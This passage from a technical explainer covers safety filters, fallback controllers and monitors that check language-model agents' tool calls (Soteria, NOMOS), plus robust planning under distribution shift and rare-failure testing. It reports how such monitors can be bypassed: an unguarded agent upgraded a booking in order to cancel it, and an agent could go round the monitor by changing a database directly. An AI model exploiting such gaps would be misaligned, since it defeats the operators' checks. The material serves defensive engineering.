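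If we count the battery's charge in whole MWh, there are 21 levels at the start of each of four hours, or 84 states. The procedure deletes 20 states for hour 4, then 15 for hour 3, 10 for hour 2 and 5 for hour 1. The remaining 34 are the invariant set. Ten such batteries behind one grid connection have about 67 trillion states, so this method suits small problems or ones that engineers can split up. The guarantee fails if the real system can move in a way that the model leaves out.

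For quantities that change continuously, engineers can use a **control barrier function**. This is a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe. If the system follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the limit h can fall quickly, but at the limit, where h = 0, it can't fall at all.

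For the battery, let t be the time in hours and u the discharge rate in megawatts (MW). The minimum charge up to hour 4 is 5 + 5t, so h = E − 5 − 5t, and the inequality becomes

u ≤ αh − 5

At the start, h is 15. With α = 1, the agent can discharge at up to 10 MW, so the filter reduces a 20 MW request to 10 MW. The permitted rate falls with h, and at h = 0 the battery must recharge at 5 MW, the charger's maximum. An agent that always discharged as fast as the filter allowed would still have about 15.5 MWh after an hour, although it would need only 10 MWh. A larger α would let it come closer to the limit.

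The method works only if the equipment can always carry out an action that satisfies the inequality. With a 4 MW charger, the battery couldn't recharge fast enough at h = 0, and engineers would need a different h. If disturbances can reduce the recharge rate, engineers also have to design h for the lowest rate.

When a system has several actions and limits, the filter chooses the allowed action closest to the proposed one. This is a projection, like the ones that correct a diffusion model's output, but it applies to one action at a time. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods typically work locally and are sensitive to their settings. A robot among many obstacles can therefore stay safe but still take a poor route.

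A **predictive safety filter** doesn't need an invariant set for the whole operation. Before each action, it searches for a short backup plan u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²
subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), every limit at every step, and x_N ∈ S_f

where S_f is a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe. The system carries out u₀ and stores the other actions. If the next search fails, it follows the stored plan, which remains feasible as long as the model is right.

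If the agent proposes to sell 20 MWh in hour 1, the filter reduces this to 10 MWh, followed by two hours of recharging. Without the final condition, a filter that looked only two hours ahead would allow the full sale. To allow for disturbances, engineers tighten the limits so that the backup plan works for every disturbance within the stated bounds. For example, if the recharge rate can fall to 4 MWh an hour, the filter permits a sale of only 8 MWh.

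All three methods fail if a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound. Operators also need statistical monitoring to detect when the model no longer fits the system, for instance because the charger has become slower.

### Soteria: proving a plan before execution

Language-model agents often act through software tools, for example to cancel a booking or write a file. Here too, a tool call that is harmless alone can break a rule because of what comes before or after it. An airline may allow a cancellation only after the agent has checked that the passenger hasn't flown yet. If an agent must read back every file it writes, writing a file commits it to a later step, much like the delivery in hour 4.

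He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check an agent's plan against such rules before the agent calls any tool. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, and people correct the result. The agent then writes its plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. An automated verifier called Dafny tries to prove three properties:

- **Tool preconditions.** Every call has valid inputs: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P, where Σ(s) is everything known at step s, g is the condition for taking this branch, and P is what the tool requires.
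- **Progress.** The plan can't get stuck: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one branch is always open. The verifier also rejects steps that no run could ever reach.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path to the end of the plan satisfies every rule.

For example, a plan might look up a booking, cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old, and otherwise refuse. The two branches cover every case, so the plan can't get stuck. But the verifier rejects the plan because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. If the branches were instead for bookings under 24 hours old and over 24 hours old, the plan would fail the progress test, because neither branch would cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

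The agent gets up to eight retries to repair a rejected plan. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed within that limit when the agent could reuse procedures the verifier had already approved, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the rules before the tool runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for an alternative. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as described. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, Soteria stops the run.

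He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows the results for two of them, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks (number) | Model | Completed, no guard | Completed without a violation, no guard | Completed with Soteria | Violations, no guard | Violations with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 29 | 0 |
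| Airline (50) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | 11 | 0 |
| Retail (114) | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 25 | 0 |
| Retail (114) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 17 | 0 |
| Files and documents (43) | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 42 | 0 |
| Files and documents (43) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 34 | 0 |

The zero violation counts are not very surprising, because the monitor blocks calls that would break a rule and the counts appear to use the same rules. They show that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the whole policy. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the test results helped improve the rules.

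In the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan cut violations from 29 to 13, and a verified plan with reusable procedures cut them to 12. Adding the monitor eliminated them and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%.

The plan also seems to help by guiding the agent's next step. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. With Soteria, it always made the change. Much of the gain in retail therefore probably comes from better guidance rather than from blocking bad calls.

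The gain in completed tasks is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs of the airline tasks, with three retries instead of eight, Soteria completed 50.8% on average. AgentSpec, a simpler monitor that checks calls without a verified plan, completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in violations was clearer. Soteria had none, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

Planning also affects cost. An airline task run on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cut their cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

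One failure shows how hard it is to write complete rules. An unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark counted this as a success. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked whether the passenger had flown. But its cancellation rule accepts any earlier look-up that shows a business-class cabin, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the flight check would seem to satisfy the rule. Preventing this would require a separate rule against upgrading a booking in order to cancel it.

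### NOMOS: turning a written policy into checks

In Soteria, people spent a few hours on the rules for each set of tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of this work. Its system, from the company Corners, uses a language model to turn each clause of a policy into possible rules, and a conventional program repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The system then checks each tool call against the remaining rules in a few microseconds, without using a language model.

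Each rule either forbids a tool call while some condition holds or requires a condition to hold before the call. If the information needed to check the condition is missing, a requirement blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through. The checks use only tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

Of the 79 candidate rules translated from the airline policy, 29 (37%) had a structural defect, as did 7 of the 53 (13%) from the retail policy. For example, the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two look-up tools that perform it. No conversation could have continued under this rule, so a safety rule can itself destroy recursive feasibility.

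In a separate test, Yu and colleagues turned off all the repairs, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. With the repairs on, every rule worked. But the program checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

A rule can also work as written but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time staff should send them. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests from successful runs.

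They then tested the system with a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, on the same airline and retail benchmarks as Soteria. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no checks | NOMOS, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
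| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell substantially, but the changes in completed tasks could be due to chance. On the airline tasks, the 95% interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 18. There is better evidence that consistency improved, as the probability that three attempts at the same airline task all succeed rose from 23% to 37%.

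Some runs succeeded without the agent changing anything. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the checks raised the completion rate on airline tasks from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). The agent made only 28 changes across all 250 runs, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful ones. In those tasks, refusing the customer's request was apparently the right outcome. A company whose customers mostly make valid requests might see a smaller benefit.

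The violation rates also depend on the rules used to measure them. An audit found two policy clauses that the handwritten rules didn't fully cover. When Yu and colleagues added rules for these clauses, the measured retail violation rate with NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The rate rose because the translated rules lacked the same clauses. NOMOS can't enforce a clause that it didn't translate, and it found rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

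Wrongly blocked calls are harder to count. In recorded airline runs, the translated rules would have blocked 228 calls, and the handwritten rules blocked all of them too. This agreement doesn't show that the blocks were correct, because both sets of rules block cabin changes on basic-economy bookings, which the policy allows. When Yu and colleagues examined 43 refusals from successful airline runs, they found four that were wrong for this reason. Many other disputed refusals depended on whether a customer's single "yes" covers several changes or only one. If it covers several, the gain in retail tasks completed without a violation falls from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7.

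Cross-checking could catch some translation errors earlier. In *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a language model separately derives a list of checks and a model of the allowed actions from the same manual. A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that one accepts and the other rejects, similar to how ORSMT compares mathematics and code. In their example, a company must use a monitor from stock if it has one, so a sequence that orders a new one when one is in stock should fail. Anand and colleagues use the method to build tests for agents, but it could also help to review rules before use. Like ORSMT's comparison, it would miss errors that both versions share.

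### A fallback that can take over in time

Blocking an action isn't always enough, because doing nothing can also be unsafe. If the battery holds 12 MWh after hour 1 and stays idle in hour 2, it can no longer reach 20 MWh by hour 4. The company needs an active fallback, in this case recharging at the full rate.

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to keep actions within limits while a system runs. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can keep it safe. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller don't depend on it.

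The monitor has to act early enough to keep the battery above its minimum charge. Suppose the agent can discharge the battery at 20 MW. Because the minimum charge also rises by 5 MWh an hour, the margin above it can shrink by 25 MWh an hour. If the monitor takes a reading every 15 minutes, the margin can shrink by 6.25 MWh between readings, so the monitor has to start the fallback whenever the margin is below 6.25 MWh.

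If a person had to approve the switch and took half an hour, the company would need another 12.5 MWh of margin, or 18.75 MWh in total. A full battery starts with only 15 MWh of margin, so the agent could never sell anything. The fallback therefore has to start automatically, and people can then decide what to do next.

Dai and colleagues describe fallback as a way of operating that engineers design in advance, as opposed to something staff improvise. They tie each measured signal to a trigger and an action, with responses that become stronger as a problem continues. Crossing a hard threshold reduces the actions available to the agent. If the problem persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise further commitments. For the battery, such a scheme might look like this:

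| Signal | Trigger | Action | Who may resume normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above the minimum charge | Below 6.25 MWh | Recharge at the full rate | The monitor, once the margin exceeds 8 MWh |
| Corrections by the safety filter | Three in one day | Halve the agent's sales limit | The shift supervisor |
| Measured recharge rate | Below 5 MWh an hour | Stop sales, recharge and warn the grid operator | The responsible engineer, after updating the model |
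| Charge gauge | No reading for five minutes | Stop sales and recharge | A technician, after testing the gauge |

The numbers are illustrative, but each row needs a named person or program that can end the fallback. The margin for resuming is larger than the one that triggers the fallback because otherwise the system could switch back and forth every few minutes. The agent shouldn't be able to authorise its own return or supply the only evidence for it. An engineer who restarts the system after a model error must also correct the model, or the same failure can recur.

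Dai and colleagues recommend logging each escalation with the state, the trigger, the action and the reason. They also treat repeated corrections as a warning. A filter that corrects the agent every hour may be keeping the operation safe, but such frequent corrections suggest that the agent or the model is wrong.

Choosing a threshold means balancing missed problems, false alarms, delays and the work for human reviewers. If 200 batteries each take a reading every 15 minutes, there are 19,200 readings a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 19 false alarms daily. If staff have to investigate each one, they may start approving restarts without looking closely.

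The fallback can be simple. For inventory, Dai and colleagues suggest established rules such as the (s, S) policy, under which, whenever stock falls to s, a company orders enough to bring it up to S. For a software agent, the company can remove permission to change records and pass the case to a person. This handover works best when the records are consistent. If the agent stops after cancelling a booking but before issuing the refund, someone has to finish the task.

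### Official guidance and control-room practice

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is guidance on using AI in the systems that run power stations, water plants and other industrial equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. According to the guidance, AI can make these systems more efficient and improve decisions, but owners and operators are responsible for managing the risks.

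CISA gives two examples of these risks: models of an industrial process that drift, and ways to bypass safety processes. Either could defeat the methods above. If the charger slows to 4 MWh an hour but the model still uses 5, the filter will let the agent sell 10 MWh in hour 1 when only 8 are safe. A monitor such as Soteria's can block only the calls that pass through it, so if an agent can also change the database directly, the company has to close that route or put a check on it.

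NLR, a US national laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, a language model to help electricity control-room operators interpret data and models and make decisions (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). The operator decides whether to act on the model's suggestions but, as Cummings warns, may accept a wrong one under time pressure. A utility can reduce that risk by testing each suggestion in a power-flow simulation and checking it against the grid's operating limits before the operator sees it.

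## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

When conditions change, a model may propose more infeasible plans, and a plan that was feasible under the forecast may fail. A checker with current data stops the infeasible proposals, but it can't protect against events that happen after the check. To handle those, a company has to plan for conditions other than the forecast, notice quickly when conditions change, or both.

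### Worse proposals and outdated plans

Suppose warehouse 1 loses a rack, which cuts its capacity from 50 units to 40. A model trained on old plans may keep proposing (50, 40, 10). A checker that uses the new capacity rejects this plan every time, so nobody carries it out, but the repeated attempts cause delay. If the share of feasible proposals falls from 65% to 10%, the average number of attempts rises from about 1.5 to 10, and more requests end in the fallback. Even describing a problem in a new way can have this effect, as in Sharma and Sharma's scheduling tests.

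Now suppose the capacity is still 50 when the checker accepts (50, 40, 10) in the evening, but a customer returns five units to warehouse 1 overnight, so in the morning it has room for only 45 more. The check was correct, and a more accurate model would have proposed the same plan. Only a plan that left room for at least five more units at warehouse 1 would have worked.

Cheng and colleagues list several reasons why the distribution during deployment can differ from the nominal distribution, which comes from past data. A company may enter a new region or season, or demand may depend on something the company can observe, such as the weather. The distribution can also result from many agents reacting to each other, as when every driver avoids the same traffic jam.

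### An order placed before demand is known

In the earlier stock-ordering example, demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 9. The best order is about 126 units (125.6 before rounding). With that order, stock runs out in 10% of periods and the average cost is 35.1 per period.

If mean demand rises to 120 and the company keeps ordering the same amount, stock runs out with probability

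P(D > 125.6) = 1 − Φ((125.6 − 120)/20) = 1 − Φ(0.28) ≈ 39%

where D is demand and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable stays below z. The average cost rises to 60.4. If the mean falls to 80 instead, the company orders too much, but the cost rises only to 46.4 because surplus units are cheap.

An order of 126 units breaks no limit, so a checker would accept it. But suppose the company has promised that stock will run out in at most 10% of periods. The order satisfies this chance constraint under the nominal distribution but violates it after the shift.

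### Planning against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single nominal distribution with an ambiguity set, 𝒫, and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case average cost:

min over x of max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[C(x, D)]

Here x is the order, C is the cost and E_Q is the average under distribution Q. We can picture an opponent who sees the order and then picks the distribution in the set with the highest average cost. The result depends heavily on which distributions the set contains.

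A moment set contains every distribution with given summary figures, such as the mean and standard deviation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, trace the field back to Scarf, who studied a robust version of this ordering problem in 1958. If the company knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robust order is

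μ + σ(b − h)/(2√(bh)) = 100 + 20 × 8/6 ≈ 126.7

where b = 9 is the cost of a missing unit and h = 1 the cost of an unsold one. In the worst case, demand is 160 in one period out of ten and 93.3 in the others, and the average cost is 60. The order is almost the same as before, because this set covers any shape of distribution but keeps the mean at 100. If the mean rises to 120, stock still runs out about 37% of the time.

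A divergence set contains the distributions whose probabilities stay close to the nominal ones, measured for example by the KL divergence. Such sets are convenient for chance constraints because, by a result Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite, a robust chance constraint over a KL set is equivalent to an ordinary one with a smaller permitted violation rate. In the example, a KL radius of 0.1 just includes a rise in the mean of about 9 units. To keep shortages at or below 10% for every distribution in the set, the company has to plan for 1.7% under the nominal distribution, which means ordering about 143 units.

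Divergence sets have a weakness when the nominal distribution is a list of past demands. In the usual version, the opponent can make a recorded demand more frequent but can't introduce one the company has never recorded. If the highest recorded demand is 148, no distribution in the set includes a demand of 160. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside such a set however much data the company has.

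A Wasserstein set avoids this problem by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The first-order Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average movement, so raising every demand by 5 units gives a distance of 5. A Wasserstein ball contains all the distributions whose distance from the nominal one is at most a given radius. Within the ball, the opponent may move demand to values that nobody has recorded.

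### A robust order that doesn't change

In the ordering example, the first-order ball doesn't change the order. Raising 1% of demands by 500 units also gives a distance of 5 (0.01 × 500). At 9 per missing unit, this adds nearly 45 to the average cost. Ordering a little more can't avoid that extra cost, since a demand of around 600 exceeds any sensible order.

With even rarer and larger surges, the opponent can bring the extra cost as close to 9 × 5 = 45 as it likes. It can't go above 45, because moving demand by one unit never adds more than 9. For a radius ε, the worst-case cost of any order x is therefore

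nominal cost of x + 9ε

Adding the same amount to every order doesn't change which one is cheapest, so the robust order is still 125.6 whatever the radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general result. If the cost is convex in the uncertain quantity and that quantity can take any value, the worst case equals the average cost over the past data plus κε, where κ is the steepest slope of the cost. They note that κ doesn't depend on the decision in the ordering problem, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same solutions. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) credits this equivalence to them. The proof also allows negative demand, but that makes no difference in this example because a shortage costs more than a surplus.

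An upper limit on demand can change how much the company should order. If demand can't exceed 200 and the radius is so large that any distribution between 0 and 200 is possible, the company should order 180 units. The worst-case cost is then 180, whether demand is 0 and all 180 units go unsold or demand is 200 and the company is 20 units short.

The ball's effect also depends on the company's goal. Suppose the company wants stock to run out in at most 10% of periods under every distribution in the ball. The opponent then needs only a small movement to lift demands just above the order. A radius of 1 unit raises the required order from 126 to about 144, although the same ball leaves the cheapest order unchanged.

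Another way to rule out extreme surges is to use the second-order distance, the square root of the average squared movement. Raising 1% of demands by 500 units then gives a distance of √(0.01 × 500²) = 50 instead of 5. The dual form of the problem gives a simple answer for the example:

robust order = 125.6 + ε(b − h)/(2√(bh)) = 125.6 + 1.33ε
worst-case cost = 35.1 + ε√(bh) = 35.1 + 3ε

In the worst case, the highest 10% of demands rise by 3ε units and the rest fall by ε/3. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) also finds that the order depends on the second-order radius, in a version of the problem with one past observation.

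A robust order can be smaller than the nominal one. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), a profit-maximising seller orders 116.60 units under the nominal distribution, but 111.54 with a second-order radius of 10. A drop in demand hurts this seller most, because the seller still has to pay for unsold stock but faces no penalty for missed sales.

### Choosing the radius

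Statistical theory offers one way to choose the radius. If the past data are independent draws from the true distribution, and extreme values are rare enough, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius for which the ball contains that distribution with probability 1 − β:

ε = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2))

This holds for large N, where N is the number of observations, m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one product and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much with ten. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that a much smaller radius can be enough to guarantee performance. In an ordering problem with d predictors of demand, a radius of roughly √(d/N) is sufficient.

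Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that their formula leads to overcautious decisions, and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate radius on data held back from the calculation. Both methods address the error from limited data, but assume that the future follows the same distribution as the past. The formula's radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, even though the risk of a shift in the distribution may not decrease.

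Dai and colleagues instead recommend setting the radius from past periods of stress. If mean demand was 112 in the company's worst month and the spread was the same as usual, that month lies at a distance of 12 from the nominal distribution, so a radius of 12 would have covered it. This approach is better suited to distribution shift, but it still assumes that the next crisis won't be much larger than the last.

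### The cost of robust plans

A common objection is that robust plans waste money in ordinary times. The table gives average costs per period in the ordering example for several second-order radii:

| Radius | Order | Guaranteed cost within the radius | Cost if nothing changes | Cost if the mean rises to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| 5 | 132.3 | 50.1 | 36.8 | 45.2 |
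| 10 | 139.0 | 65.1 | 40.9 | 37.3 |
| 20 | 152.3 | 95.1 | 52.6 | 36.8 |

The objection holds for large radii. Moving from a radius of 10 to 20 adds 11.7 to the cost per period in ordinary times and saves only 0.5 after this shift. But small radii add little cost. A radius of 5 adds 1.7 per period, about 5%, and saves 15.2 when the mean rises.

Dai and colleagues reply that a company should always report the nominal and robust results together, so that managers and regulators can see what the protection costs. With a radius of 10, the company pays 5.8 extra in an ordinary period and saves 23.1 in a period when mean demand shifts to 120. The larger order therefore lowers average cost if such shifts occur in more than about 20% of periods. This calculation needs an estimate of how often shifts occur, which the radius doesn't provide.

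Another response to the objection is to minimise regret, the difference between a plan's cost and the lowest cost achievable under the same distribution. Suppose demand stays Gaussian with the same spread, but its mean may be anywhere from 100 to 120. An order of about 137 units then costs at most 4.2 more per period than the best order for the actual mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* applies this criterion to Wasserstein balls.

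### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a forecaster's past errors without assuming they follow a bell-shaped curve. Suppose the company has 99 past errors, each the actual demand minus the forecast. It sorts them and adds the 90th smallest to the new forecast. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the old ones, the order covers demand at least 90% of the time. In the example, the margin would be close to 25.6 units, giving the same order of about 126.

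With K past errors and a permitted failure rate of δ, the margin is the error at rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent errors from one fixed distribution satisfy this. If the mean rises to 120 and the forecast doesn't, the new errors are on average 20 units higher than the old ones, and the order covers demand only about 61% of the time.

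A plan that covers many steps needs a margin for all of them together, because the chances of failure at each step add up. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the largest scaled error across all times and moving objects as a single score. A margin that covers this score in 90% of cases also covers the entire plan in those cases.

Robust conformal prediction widens the margin to allow for a shift in conditions. Suppose every error may grow by up to 5 units, and a further 5% of periods may be completely different. The company then takes the 95th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th and adds 5 units, which gives an order of about 138. As with an ambiguity set, someone has to choose the limits of 5 units and 5%, and the guarantee no longer holds if the shift exceeds them.

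Rahaman and colleagues reduce the extra margin by using a quantity the system can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate data for any given density. When the density changes, the program generates new calibration data and recalculates the margin, allowing for the model's errors. In their simulations of a robot moving among other agents, an earlier conformal method without this adjustment led to more safety violations.

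Their guarantee depends on a measurable quantity that captures the shift and an allowance large enough to cover the model's errors. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a similar limit in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They use a generative model to represent changes such as fog and prove that an image classifier withstands them, so their guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents those changes.

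Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the margin after each result. For example, the company could raise it by 9 units after every shortage and lower it by 1 unit after every period without one. If there are m shortages in 1,000 periods, the total change in the margin is

9m − (1,000 − m) = 10m − 1,000

If the margin ends 20 units higher than it began, then there were m = 102 shortages, a rate of 10.2%. This holds for any distribution of demand. But the method guarantees only the average over time, and all 102 shortages could occur in the busiest months. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for this reason, since a robot has to avoid collisions on every run. The average may be enough for stock orders.

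### Detecting a change

A company can also keep its usual order until the data show that demand has changed. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. To detect a rise in the mean from 100 to 120, the company starts with S = 0 and updates it after each day's demand Dₜ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Dₜ − 110)

The number 110 is halfway between the old and new means. Before the change, S usually drifts down and stays near zero. Afterwards it rises by 10 a day on average. The program raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, say 80. If the first seven demands after the change are 115, 128, 105, 131, 122, 138 and 119, then S takes the values 5, 23, 18, 39, 51, 79 and 88. The alarm comes on the seventh day, although no single demand was extraordinary.

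A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For independent Gaussian demands with a standard deviation of 20, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after the mean rises to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 days | 6 days |
| 80 | 340 days | 8 days |
| 100 | 940 days | 10 days |

Each increase of 20 adds about two days to the delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. This makes CUSUM useful when a company can tolerate a short delay.

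In the example, eight days of delay cost about 200 more than ordering the right amount from the start. The robust order with a radius of 10 would cost about 18 more over those eight days, but it costs 5.8 more on every ordinary day, or about 2,100 a year. Detection is therefore much cheaper than the robust order if such shifts are rare. But when a single failure is unacceptable, as with a collision or a power cut, the company needs enough margin to stay safe until the alarm goes off.

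CUSUM works best for the change it was designed to detect. If the mean rises only to 105, S still tends to drift down, and an alarm with a threshold of 80 takes about 77 days on average. Meanwhile, stock runs out in about 15% of periods instead of 10%. Demand that stays high for several days, such as around holidays, can cause more false alarms than the table shows.

The same method can monitor the share of a model's plans that the checker rejects. A steady rise in rejections may be the earliest sign that conditions have moved away from the training data. This monitoring wouldn't detect the change in the ordering example, because the checker there never rejects anything.

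### Generative planners in changed conditions

Much of the evidence about generative planners under changed conditions comes from robotics, where researchers can block a path or add an obstacle after training. *From Noise to Control* (2026) compared nine methods on eight robot object-handling tasks, such as closing a drawer. The training demonstrations contained several ways to do each task. In two changed scenes, only one of those ways still worked. In a third, none did, and the robot received one new demonstration.

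Across the changed scenes, a standard diffusion policy succeeded in 19.8% of attempts on average. The two best existing methods reached about 43%, and the paper's method, a diffusion policy with adjustable parameters, reached 95.0%. Results differed widely between tasks. When closing the drawer, the standard diffusion policy still succeeded in 100% of attempts in one changed scene and 88.3% in another.

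The average may be so low because a policy can learn a valid path but usually choose a blocked one. For example, if it has learned four ways to do a task and chooses among them equally often, blocking three limits its success rate to 25%. With a checker that can test paths in advance, it would take about four attempts on average to find the valid one. Retries can't help if every learned path is blocked. The 95.0% also partly measures how well the new method learns from an extra demonstration, and the success rates don't separate broken constraints from other failures.

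A path corrected by projection may be feasible but still poor. In an example from *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), early random noise moves a sample towards a region unlike anything in the training data. Projection then keeps it there because the region satisfies the new constraint, even though the training data include other valid paths. But in the earlier test of projected diffusion by Christopher and colleagues, every path avoided obstacles that were absent from the training data. Whether projection works after a shift therefore seems to depend on where the new obstacles lie.

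For stock decisions, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a benchmark of 1,320 problems, of which 720 use synthetic demand and 600 use real data. Demand can jump, drift or follow the seasons, and in some problems deliveries arrive late or never. The decision-maker begins with only five past demand figures. The table shows the average profit on a normalised scale, where higher is better, with Gemini 3 Flash as the language model:

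| Who decides | Average result |
|---|---|
| A standard inventory formula | 0.445 |
| The language model | 0.494 |
| The formula, using the model's estimates | 0.501 |
| The model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The margins of error are just under 0.02, so the combination in which the model makes the final decision is clearly the best. The model detected sudden changes in demand and lost deliveries well. It also used general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer. But it sometimes treated random variation as a shift, the same kind of false alarm that CUSUM produces. It was also worse than the formula at tracking orders that take a long time to arrive.

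The comparison puts the formula at a disadvantage because the formula estimates demand from the entire history and cannot detect a change. After 50 days with a mean of 100 and 10 days with a mean of 120, the overall average is only about 103. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that one could add change detection or trend estimates, but argue that no single method covers every kind of shift. Their results therefore don't show that a language model is better than a formula combined with CUSUM. They also measure profit, not feasibility, because the decision-maker may order any quantity.

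Letting people make the final decision improved the results further. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed stock in three problems based on real data. Those who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula without a person. When participants could only give the model general guidance every few periods, the average was 0.464. Participants helped most when the model's assessment of the situation was wrong, for example when it had not detected a lost delivery.

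## How are rare, costly failures found before deployment?

Ordinary testing rarely finds a failure that occurs once in a million cases, so engineers search for such failures deliberately. They concentrate a simulation on dangerous conditions, or use a program that looks for scenarios where the system fails. A search that finds no failures proves that none exist only if it covers every case in a stated set.

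### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. By the same formula, a bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, which is more than eight years of testing at 1,000 plans a day. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

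The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose 1% of days are stormy, and a dispatch model fails on half of those days and never on others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A tester who draws 3,000 days from the calm months sees no failures and wrongly concludes, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.1%.

Repeating tests on the same data can create false confidence. If a tester runs 10,000 plans on each of 300 recorded days, and failures depend mainly on the day, the three million plans provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials would.

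### Sampling around the threshold

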